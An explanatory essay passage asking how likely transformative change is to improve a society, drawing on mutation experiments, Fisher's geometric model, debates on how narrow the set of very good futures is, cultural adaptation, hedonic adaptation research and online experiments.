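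A virus that infects bacteria provides more evidence that a worse start leaves more room for improvement. Biologists kept some of its populations so small that harmful mutations built up. In those weakened populations, 15% of new mutations were beneficial, compared with almost none in the larger, healthier ones. Similarly, *The loci of environmental adaptation in a model eukaryote* reports that beneficial mutations in yeast are more common and more helpful in more stressful environments.

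Estimates of the share of mutations that are beneficial still vary a good deal. In 2025 Siliang Song, Jianzhi Zhang and colleagues reanalysed earlier measurements from yeast and *E. coli*. According to a referee's summary in the study's *Peer Review File*, they estimated that around 1% of the mutations that alter a protein are beneficial, which is far more than biologists had thought. The measured share of neutral mutations depends heavily on how small an effect the instruments can detect, since many mutations probably have effects too slight to measure in a laboratory. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026), a review of recent experiments, concludes that most single mutations are neutral or slightly harmful and that only a small fraction are beneficial.

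The claim that most random change makes things worse is slightly too strong even for mutations, unless very slight harms count. Most mutations do little, but among those with a clear effect, harmful ones usually far outnumber helpful ones. In the original *E. coli* strain the ratio was about three to one, and after 15,000 generations it was about six to one.

These results are also for one mutation at a time. An insertion disrupts one of the bacterium's roughly 4,000 genes, while a transformative change to a society alters many things together. A closer biological parallel might be an experiment in which biologists shield organisms from natural selection and let mutations accumulate for many generations. Li and colleagues describe several such experiments, in bacteria, yeast and fruit flies, and fitness declined. I'd expect a society to decline too if it went through many random changes and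 couldn't get rid of the bad ones.

Large changes sometimes succeed in biology. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast* notes that early adaptation to a new environment often happens through single mutations with large benefits, some of which improve several traits at once. Couce and colleagues found that more than half of the early successful mutations probably disabled a gene. When conditions have just changed, an organism may be carrying machinery it no longer needs, and breaking it is an easy way to improve. But selection picked these successes out of a huge number of mutations, most of which were never detected.

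### Where societies differ

Fisher's model has one optimum, but a society may have several. In *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026) contrast Fisher's model with one that the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932, in which evolution resembles climbing in a landscape with many peaks. A population that only moves uphill can get stuck on a low peak, because every route to a higher one first goes down. Small steps are then a handicap, as they would be for a country switching the side of the road it drives on. It has to move all its drivers on the same day, because moving a tenth of them first would cause crashes.

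Hwang and colleagues show that several peaks can appear even when there is a single ideal, if organisms have only a limited set of possible mutations and each one moves them by a fixed amount. Suppose a town has 100 fewer homes than it needs, and two developers each offer to build 120. Either project alone would help, leaving the town with 20 homes too many. Both together would leave it with 140 too many, which is further from the ideal than where it started. Judging reforms one at a time can therefore give the wrong answer about their combined effect.

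The optimum may also move. Song and Zhang argue that so few beneficial mutations spread through a whole species because the environment changes first. Zhang told SciTechDaily that mutations that were beneficial in the old environment might become harmful in the new one. Sometimes the change itself moves the optimum. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that the benefit of several well-known *E. coli* mutations depends on how common they already are. Similarly, a shop that starts opening on Sundays gains customers at first, but loses the advantage once its rivals do the same. A trial in a few places can therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if everyone took part.

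Real changes also go in some directions more often than others. About 54% of single-letter mutations in *E. coli* belong to a class called transitions, which would make up only about 33% if every mutation were equally likely. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) engineered strains with very different biases. Li and colleagues report that strains biased towards normally rare mutations had access to more beneficial ones, while strains with an exaggerated version of the usual bias had up to ten times fewer, presumably because evolution had already used up many of the good mutations of the common kind. By analogy, a society that has spent two centuries making goods cheaper might find more easy improvements in a neglected area, such as how it treats the old. This is only a suggestion, since societies may neglect some areas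 because they have already tried and failed to improve them.

Many features of a society also move together. When a city booms, its rents, wages and traffic all rise, so 100 features might vary along only four independent lines. Using n = 4 in the model is right only if the needed improvements lie along the same four lines. In that case, the chance that a random step of 0.5 helps rises from 0.6% to about 34%. If the needed improvements are spread evenly over all 100 features, even the best available direction has a cos θ of only about 0.2. A step of 0.5 needs a cos θ of more than 0.25 to help, so no available step of that size would help.

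Fisher also does not address how likely steps of different sizes are, as *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* notes. A forecaster has to estimate these probabilities separately, by looking at what is driving the change.

The hardest problem is that nobody agrees how to measure a society's distance from the optimum. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) says that even in biology, the geometric approach has had limited practical appeal because this distance is usually unknown. Measuring it for a society also requires deciding how much a lost year of life expectancy should count against a lost vote, and people with different standpoints will put the optimum in different places.

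The choice of measure can greatly change the chance of improvement. In the earlier society, 100 features are each 0.1 away from their best values, and a change moves each one by 0.1 in a random direction. Fisher's measure squares the gaps before adding them, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total. The chance of improvement is then under one in a million. If we simply add up the gaps instead, each feature that moves the right way cancels one that moves the wrong way, and the chance is about 46%. Much of that difference arises because no feature overshoots its best value. If the sizes of the moves also vary, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance under simple addition falls to about 2%.

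Both ways of adding up the gaps are reasonable, so the one-in-a-million figure isn't a forecast for any real society. But under either measure, a change that moves every feature by at least twice its gap can't make this society better, even if every feature moves in the right direction.

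## How narrow the set of very good futures is

Several writers think that very few possible futures come anywhere near the best feasible one, because a future can be excellent in most respects and still lose nearly all its value through a single mistake.

### Fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this idea in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might care about pleasant feelings but not about whether they match reality, so it would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but not value consciousness, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky considers all three futures more or less worthless, although each mind lacks only one thing.

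He doesn't want the future to resemble the present, and would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks such a galaxy would come about only if whoever shapes the future wants things like novelty and friendship, which people want because of the particular way humans evolved. A mind without boredom would have no reason to acquire it, since by its own standards nothing would be missing.

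These examples all remove a value completely. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that they are weak evidence about smaller errors. A face with no nose looks badly wrong, but a slightly longer nose doesn't ruin a face, and systems trained on many photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace suggests that people might leave out boredom when writing down human values from memory, whereas a system that learned values from examples would be more likely to get each one slightly wrong. People's values also differ already. If a future shaped by a stranger's values would be acceptable, a similar difference in an AI's values needn't be a disaster.

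Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* sets out an argument that might apply to small differences in values too. Two sets of values can recommend nearly the same actions in familiar situations, but someone with enough power to search a vast range of possibilities for the best one will end up far from anything familiar. Carlsmith quotes a comparison by the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines around San Francisco share a route as far as West Oakland, so a passenger going no further can take any of them. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, a utilitarian and a religious believer both approve of giving to charity, but with unlimited power the utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats and the believer might fill it with endless hymns.

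Carlsmith thinks this argument needs a much better account of when and why the agreement breaks down. The argument may also prove too much. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, so by this reasoning Yudkowsky should regard their ideal future as worthless. In the extreme case, people could trust only their present selves, since even reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith expects that many people with such power would do much better than the argument implies. He also observes that people have been able to live together without identical values because none of them could rearrange everything to suit themselves.

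Fragile values therefore seem most dangerous when one ruler, or one kind of mind, can shape the future without opposition. Dividing power helps only if some of those who hold it care about good things. Carlsmith gives an example where none of them do, in which competing machines each want to make a different kind of office supply.

### A utopia with hidden flaws

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* makes a related case that doesn't require an all-powerful mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what share of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly great, meaning worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. They weight these futures by likelihood but assume that people try no harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about, so their answer isn't a forecast. They compare the best futures to an island that an expedition hopes to reach, and at this stage they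 ask only how small and distant the island is, not how well the crew can navigate.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the idea on what they call a common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people would probably call this future close to perfect. If it isn't mostly great, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having this one for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit this is hard to believe, but they think the utopia could have several large hidden flaws.

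A utopia could be flawed because it is too small. If extra happy lives make the world better, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system. The inhabitants of the smaller utopia wouldn't notice the loss, because the missing people would never have existed.

Other flaws could come from decisions with no safe option. Treating digital beings as mere software could waste most of a future's value. But if they have full rights, including the vote, and multiply quickly, they may soon control society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. If space settlers can keep whatever they reach first, a few people may end up with nearly everything, while equal shares would give a lot to people who would waste it. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe untouched, which other people would see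 as throwing away almost everything worth having.

A generally free society might also ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. Or it might fill the universe with copies of one excellent life, which would be a great loss if variety matters.

History gives some reason to take hidden flaws seriously. For thousands of years most people lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjection of women, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Many people today believe that a moral catastrophe is happening, though they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and others to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases.

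The list of flaws is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because it draws on many moral views. Someone who cares only about pleasure won't count the lack of variety as a flaw, and someone who sees no value in extra lives won't mind a small population. It may be impossible to satisfy every view at once even if each is fairly easy to satisfy by itself. The flaws show that very good futures are rare only if they are serious on a single view.

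### Multiplying the factors

One mistake can destroy most of a future's value if the things that make a future good multiply together instead of adding up. Similarly, a person with good health, close friends and plenty of money may have a life much closer to the average than to the best if they are severely depressed. Forethought uses a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

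Suppose a future's value is the product of five factors. If four are 1 and the last is 0.2, the future is worth only 0.2, although the factors average 0.84. If all five were 0.84, it would be worth 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42.

The chance that a future is worth more than half the maximum is easy to work out for two factors, x and y. Their product exceeds ½ only if x is above ½ and y is above 1/(2x). Averaging over all values of x gives:

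chance = ∫ (1 − 1/(2x)) dx, from x = ½ to x = 1, = ½ − ½ ln 2 ≈ 15%

With n factors, and writing L for ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the formula becomes:

chance = 1 − ½ × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!)

The sum in brackets gets closer and closer to 2 as n grows, so the chance shrinks towards zero.

| Number of factors | Average value, independent factors | Chance of more than half, independent factors | Chance of more than half, all factors equal |
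|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.3% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08% | 13% |

The maximum is a slightly harsher standard than the best feasible future. With five factors, the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs a value of only 0.32. The chance of reaching that value is about 0.6%, which is still small but eight times the 0.08% chance when the maximum is the standard.

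The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on the factors being independent. If all five rise and fall together, a future passes the halfway mark whenever their shared value is above 0.87, which happens 13% of the time. Real factors probably have some positive correlation, because a society that is good at noticing one moral mistake should be better at noticing others. But some may conflict. If more freedom (x) always meant less safety (y), so that y = 1 − x, their product could never exceed ¼.

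If value is the average of the factors instead of their product, the chance of exceeding half the maximum is 50% however many factors there are. Losing one of five factors then lowers value by at most a fifth of the maximum. Futures above 90% of the maximum would still be rare, at about 0.03% for five factors, because nearly all the factors would have to be very high together.

The model also assumes that a factor is as likely to be near 0 as near 1. If each of the five were instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1, about 86% of futures would pass the halfway mark, even though the factors still multiply. Grace's point about noses matters here. If likely mistakes reduce each factor a little, very good futures may be common, but if they reduce some factors to 0, such futures will be rare. The model can't show which is true, so its percentages are illustrations of the danger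 rather than estimates.

### Why most moral views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill go through the main kinds of moral view and ask how hard each is to satisfy. They call a view fussy if, by its standards, a mostly-great future has less than about a 1% chance of happening without deliberate effort, and easygoing if such a future is fairly likely. They consider only views that can rank every pair of gambles consistently, which excludes any view on which some futures can't be compared.

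On a linear view, such as the total view in population ethics, twice the resources used equally well produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation would have to use nearly all those resources in close to the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than almost all others. To suggest how much better some experiences can be, they quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what other kinds of minds could feel, and they suspect that Russell was exaggerating.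 Still, there's little reason to think that human brains are near the limit of how good experiences can be.

Linear views have the drawback of implying that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A bounded view avoids this by putting a ceiling on value. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it may make no practical difference. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. Over so small a range, a smooth value curve is almost straight, so the bounded view behaves like a linear one.

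The ceiling could apply instead to humanity's own contribution. The result then depends on whether good and bad things are valued separately or together. Suppose x star systems full of good lives are worth x/(1 + x), so one system is worth ½ and no number of them is worth more than 1. Likewise, x systems full of bad lives are worth −x/(1 + x). A civilisation fills 10²² star systems, and two of them go horribly wrong. If good and bad are valued separately, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad is worth −⅔. The total is about ⅓, so the two bad systems are enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

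If we subtract the bad systems from the good ones before applying the formula, the same future scores almost exactly 1. This is the only easygoing view that Forethought finds, and it has an odd implication of its own. A million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of equally intense misery would cancel out to 0. Adding a single happy star system would then raise the score to ½ and make the future mostly great, despite the million galaxies of misery.

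Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. They show that easygoing views have some strange implications, but so do fussy views. Someone can reasonably keep an easygoing view despite its strange implications if they are more confident that a common-sense utopia would be excellent than they are in any principle for adding up value across galaxies.

Splitting one's confidence between views doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on each of two bounded views and 0.0001 on a linear one. If the three get equal weight, the average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this method sets the best feasible future at 1 on every view, however large the universe is. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would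 have cut the linear view's influence on choices of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Other ways of scaling the views give the linear one more influence, and there's no agreed way to choose between them.

### Whether people would find the target

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit when people aim for it, as powered flight shows. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore drop the assumption that hardly anyone aims for a very good future. They first ask whether most people might come to agree on what is best and want to pursue it.

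People agree about useful goods such as health and money, but that agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. After years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation in 1890 and the Church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

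Better advice, perhaps from very capable AI systems, could clear up factual mistakes and bad reasoning. That would help with disputes that are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. But better advice wouldn't make people want to follow it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken.

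Forethought sees a problem whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, people might all discover them and still not act on them, just as many people believe they should give more to charity and don't. If they don't, nothing guarantees that people who start with different values will end up with the same ones. Even two people who both want as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. This second worry depends on the set of very good futures being very narrow, so it has much less force for anyone with an easygoing view.

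Growing wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

Self-interest is also unlikely to be enough to produce a very good future. It has made the world much richer, even though few people were aiming for that. But self-interested people have little reason to create extra happy lives, and may have a reason to create miserable ones if these provide cheap labour.

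### Reaching it by bargaining

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about compromise, which requires only some people to have the right aims. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority want as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups can sometimes also share the same resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could agree to create beings who have both.

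Bargaining achieves much less when each group wants all the resources for its own specific purpose. Two groups that want to fill the galaxies with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares mostly about nature. So the linear views that make the target narrow also make compromise harder. On views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, threats could also destroy most of a future's value, even if people use only a small share of its resources to carry them out.

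The chance of a very good future also depends heavily on who holds power. If only a few people do, it's less likely that any of them has the right aims. And a majority can ban something it doesn't value, however much it matters to a minority. Knowing this is more useful for judging a proposal than any estimate of how rare the best futures are. A change that spreads power and lets minorities strike deals leaves more ways to reach a very good future than one that puts a small group in charge, even if that group means well.

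### Far below the best and far above the present

In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, hosted a week-long debate on these essays, and Moorhouse answered questions in its *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. One participant agreed that the island is tiny but questioned sailing for it. They pictured society instead as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. They suggested that since the ship will probably miss the island, it might be better to improve the ship and head for the nearest good region.

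That is sensible advice for most decisions, because it's much easier to tell whether a policy reduces disease than whether it leads towards the best feasible future. It works less well for irreversible decisions. A society that permanently settled who owns the galaxies might be comfortable with the result but never able to improve on it, like a population stuck on a low peak in Wright's landscape.

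Another participant asked why the essays assume that the future will be good on balance. The participant argued that if people redesign themselves and competition determines which beliefs spread, our descendants may be so different from us that we should expect a future of roughly neutral value. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had set bad futures aside to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider such futures negligible or very unlikely. The product model also leaves out futures worse than an empty world, because its lowest value is zero. The risk of such a future needs a separate estimate.

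Moorhouse also warned that describing a future's value as a fraction of the best feasible future's can make a good future sound barren. The common-sense utopia could be worth only a tiny fraction of the best, but its inhabitants would still have far more joy and freedom than people have today.

In the five-factor model, a future can be much better than the present and still fall far short of the best possible one. Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is 0.3 today, so the present is worth 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. A future with every factor at 0.6 is worth 0.078, which is 32 times as good as the present but less than a tenth of the maximum. If all five factors took new values at random, the result would be better than the present about 72% of the time but would exceed half the maximum only 0.08% of the time.

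If today's factors stood at 0.5 instead, a random future would be better than the present only about 27% of the time. Very good futures are equally rare in both cases, so we can't tell from their rarity whether change is likely to make things worse. A pessimist who argues that it is has to show that the present is better than most of the futures the change could bring.

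## How people and societies adapt to change and correct it

The comparisons so far leave out what people do after a change. They learn new trades, copy neighbours who are coping better and repeal laws that hurt them. In Fisher's model with 100 features, a random step half as long as the distance to the optimum typically leaves a society about 12% further away. If people then close 11% of the new gap, they are about as far from the optimum as they were before the change. But they might also have closed 11% of the original gap without the change, so not all of this repair counts as a gain.

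Human adaptability supports both sides of the dispute. If people can get used to almost anything, new conditions are less dangerous than they look. But people have spent generations adapting to present conditions, so they are probably well suited to them and would lose something if those conditions changed. Both can be true, because the loss comes at once, while adapting to the new conditions takes time. How people adapt determines how bad the period in between is and whether it ends.

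### Learning from other people

Humans live across a wider range than any other land vertebrate. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that people manage this by copying what earlier generations learned. Intelligence is a common explanation, but they argue that it isn't enough, because nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one difficult place.

In 1846 sea ice trapped John Franklin's two ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. His expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, and the crew had two years to learn to live off the land. They all died, although the island was rich in game and the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters on the island. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught his crew to make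 skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs, and he went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

A society can also lose what it knows. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but couldn't make them. For about 40 years they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams, and their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862, the Polar Inuit immediately took up the lost tools, and their population grew again.

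In both cases people recovered or survived because somebody nearby already knew what to do. A change that puts the whole world in new conditions at once leaves nobody to learn from, so people would have to slowly work out what to do themselves.

Much of what people copy works for reasons they don't know. Cooks in the Americas traditionally add wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. Henrich (2023) reports in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that when researchers asked about the ash, people said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary.

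Manioc, also called cassava, is a more disputed example. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that more than 600 million people rely on its bitter varieties, which contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of their day making these roots safe to eat. The steps up to and including boiling remove the bitterness and most of the cyanide, so anyone can tell that they help. The women then leave the manioc to stand for a few days, which removes the rest of the cyanide. The amount left after boiling is too small to taste, as *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out, but it can cause serious illness over many years. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argued that nobody could have traced such an illness to its cause, so the last step must survive because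 people copy their elders faithfully.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler explanation. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, whether the last step changes the taste. Dufour replied that the manioc ferments while it stands, which gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. Waiting also takes them very little effort. Mercier and Morin admit that people may like the taste only because they grew up with it, and they propose giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. A forum post, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, suggests that the Tukanoans' bodies may have evolved to clear cyanide better, though its author has no direct evidence of this.

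Whichever explanation is right, the cooks don't keep the last step because they know it prevents disease. A quicker method that made equally tasty bread could therefore harm them without anyone noticing for years.

The history of manioc in Africa shows how slowly people can notice harm. The plant reached West Africa more than 400 years ago. In the Kahemba area of the Democratic Republic of Congo, women are supposed to soak the roots for three or four nights and then dry them in the sun, but *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that they often cut this short during droughts or when trade is heavy. Eating badly processed manioc and little protein for several weeks can lead to konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) reports that more than 1,000 people developed the disease during a 1981 drought in Mozambique, and that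 doctors at first suspected a virus. In the Congo, health workers mistook some cases for polio. Decades after an Italian doctor first described the disease, researchers found that wetting the flour removes much of the cyanide, and villages in Mozambique and Tanzania have accepted the method.

Konzo is a better warning about side effects than about reformers who discard old customs, which is how it is sometimes used. The affected families already had a safe way to process cassava, and they abandoned it because they were hungry or because buyers were paying well.

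### When inherited habits no longer fit

Copying others works badly when the world has changed since they learned what they know. The economist Nunn (2022) calls the result "mismatch" in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* and explains it with a small model.

In each generation, everyone picks one of two practices for life. The right practice gives a payoff of β and the wrong one −β. Some people, the learners, find out which practice is right, which reduces their payoff by κ. The rest, the traditionalists, copy a random member of the previous generation without this reduction. In each generation, a shock occurs with probability Δ, after which the two practices are equally likely to be right.

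A learner always gets β − κ. A traditionalist does well if most people are learners, because there is then a good chance of copying someone who checked. As traditionalists become more common, they increasingly copy each other and do worse. If the more successful strategy spreads, the share of traditionalists settles where both strategies do equally well:

x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

When Δβ is at least as large as κ, conditions change too often for copying to be worthwhile, so everyone is a learner. After a shock that reverses which practice is right, the learners switch at once, and the share of people still following the old practice after t generations is xᵗ. The figures below assume that finding out which practice is right uses up 30% of the benefit of following it.

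| Chance of a shock per generation | Share who follow tradition | Still following the old practice after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% | 41% |
| 20% | 42% | 7% |
| 30% | none | none |

A society that has experienced only slow change therefore responds most slowly to a large change. In the top row, half the people would still follow the old practice after 14 generations, or about 350 years.

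The model probably exaggerates the delay for modern societies, because nobody in it can copy people of their own age or change their mind. It also understates what tradition can do, because traditionalists end up doing exactly as well as learners (β − κ), so the society as a whole gains nothing from copying. Boyd and colleagues would object that real people also improve on what they copy, which is how the Inuit came to have bows that no individual could have invented.

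But mismatch does happen in practice. Indians who move to another state tend to keep buying the foods they grew up with, even where those foods are expensive. Nunn reports research by David Atkin in which the worst-affected migrants ate 7% fewer calories than they would have with local tastes, in a country where many children are malnourished. Nunn also thinks mismatch explains why Americans are optimistic about people's chances of rising from poverty. In a comparison of five rich countries, Americans were the most optimistic, although mobility was lowest in the United States. Their belief would have been much closer to the truth in the nineteenth century.

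People also disagree more while a society is switching. When 80% of people are traditionalists, about half the population follows each practice after three generations, and many on both sides sincerely defend what their elders taught them. A change that everyone would eventually accept could still cause decades of conflict. Nunn's model gives some reason to hope that deliberate help can work, since persuading people once leaves more good examples for every later generation to copy.

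### How far people get used to things

Individuals also adapt, coming to feel much the same about new conditions as they did about the old ones. The most famous evidence is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), for which the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who hadn't won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, average ratings of present happiness were 4.00 for the winners, 3.82 for the comparison group and 2.96 for the accident victims. The winners also took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday things such as talking with a friend.

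The accident victims were clearly less happy than either of the other groups, though popular accounts often say they ended up as happy as the winners. Surprisingly, the victims still rated themselves above the middle of the scale. The finding about winners is weak because the groups were so small. With 22 people in each, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is very large for research on happiness. Brickman and his colleagues also interviewed people only once, so they couldn't measure how anyone's happiness had changed.

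*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, used much better data than earlier research, from a survey of a large sample of Swedish lottery players. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than other players, and the difference lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

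Richard Lucas used annual surveys of the same people to compare their life satisfaction before and after they became disabled. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), he followed 679 Germans for an average of seven years before and seven years after, and a smaller British group for less time. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who also used British data, estimated a larger recovery in 2008, with people regaining 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was.

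How fully people recover depends a good deal on the event. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Andrew Clark and colleagues analysed twenty years of German surveys. Their results were consistent with people recovering fully from divorce and the death of a spouse, and with the happiness from marriage fading completely. But men who stayed unemployed hardly adapted. Anyone forecasting that a transformation will leave many people without work or in poor health can't assume that those people will get used to it.

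Even complete adaptation would only partly support optimism. If people get used to losses, they also get used to gains, so a transformation that made everyone richer might leave them feeling much as before. Getting used to a loss also doesn't always make it harmless. A prisoner who has stopped minding captivity has lost little if pleasure is all that makes a life good, but is still missing something important if freedom matters too.

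### Trying things and dropping the failures

People can try a change on a small scale and drop it if it fails, without waiting for customs to evolve or feelings to adjust. Websites constantly do this by showing a new design to a random group of visitors and the old one to the rest.

Ron Kohavi, who ran such experiments at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke reported in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that about a third of Microsoft's experiments had good results, a third made no real difference and a third made things worse. At Google and at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only about 10–20% had good results. The people who proposed these changes knew the products well and were trying to improve them, but most of the changes didn't help, as Fisher's model would predict for products that were already close to their best.

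They were also bad at telling which ideas were good. A Bing employee once suggested changing how ad headlines were displayed. Managers gave the idea low priority, and it waited more than six months before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

Testing can make such unreliable ideas very useful. Suppose a firm has 99 ideas, of which 33 would raise sales by 1% each, 33 would lower them by 1% each and 33 would have no effect. Adopting them all would hardly change sales, but testing them all and keeping only the ones that work would raise sales by about 39% (1.01³³ ≈ 1.39).

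Social programmes have a similar record. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit organisation, reviewed 90 educational programmes that the US government's education research institute had tested in randomised trials. Only 11 (12%) had clearly positive effects. Most of the others did no harm but worked little better than what schools were already doing. Some well-meant programmes do cause harm. Several American states took teenagers to visit prisons to frighten them away from crime, but when Anthony Petrosino and colleagues combined the results of randomised trials, they found that these visits made teenagers more likely to offend.

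A low success rate is a strong argument against adopting an untested change everywhere, but a weak one against change that people can test and reverse. Trials can still miss some effects. For example, the people who run a website may learn within two weeks that a design keeps readers on the site for longer, but never learn whether those readers later regretted staying up.

### Asking why it hasn't happened already

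Some changes are too large or too slow to test properly, so it would help to have a way of judging them in advance. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose one for drugs and other interventions that are meant to improve healthy people. They start from the worry that evolution has produced bodies far more complex than anything engineers can design, while doctors often fail even to repair them. (Some historians think medicine did more harm than good until about 1900.) Anyone proposing an improvement should therefore be able to explain why humans haven't already evolved to be that way. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer:

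- Conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. A treatment that gave people more mental energy but burned more calories might have harmed hunter-gatherers and still be good for people with plenty to eat.
- Evolution favoured something other than what people want. Contraception lowers the number of children people have, so natural selection would hardly have produced a liking for it, but many people are glad to use it.
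- Evolution couldn't get there. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. It would be best if everyone had exactly one, but when two such people have a child, there is a 25% chance that the child will inherit both copies. A medicine that supplied the protection without the gene would avoid this problem.

Evolution may also not have had time. A mutation that improves fitness by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population.

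If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution unless there is other good evidence that the intervention is safe. Their example is a stimulant that reduces the need for sleep. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely do with less of it. But sleep has other functions that scientists poorly understand, so nobody can yet explain why humans didn't evolve to need less. The question is meant to supplement clinical trials, and can help researchers choose which treatments to test and which side effects to look for.

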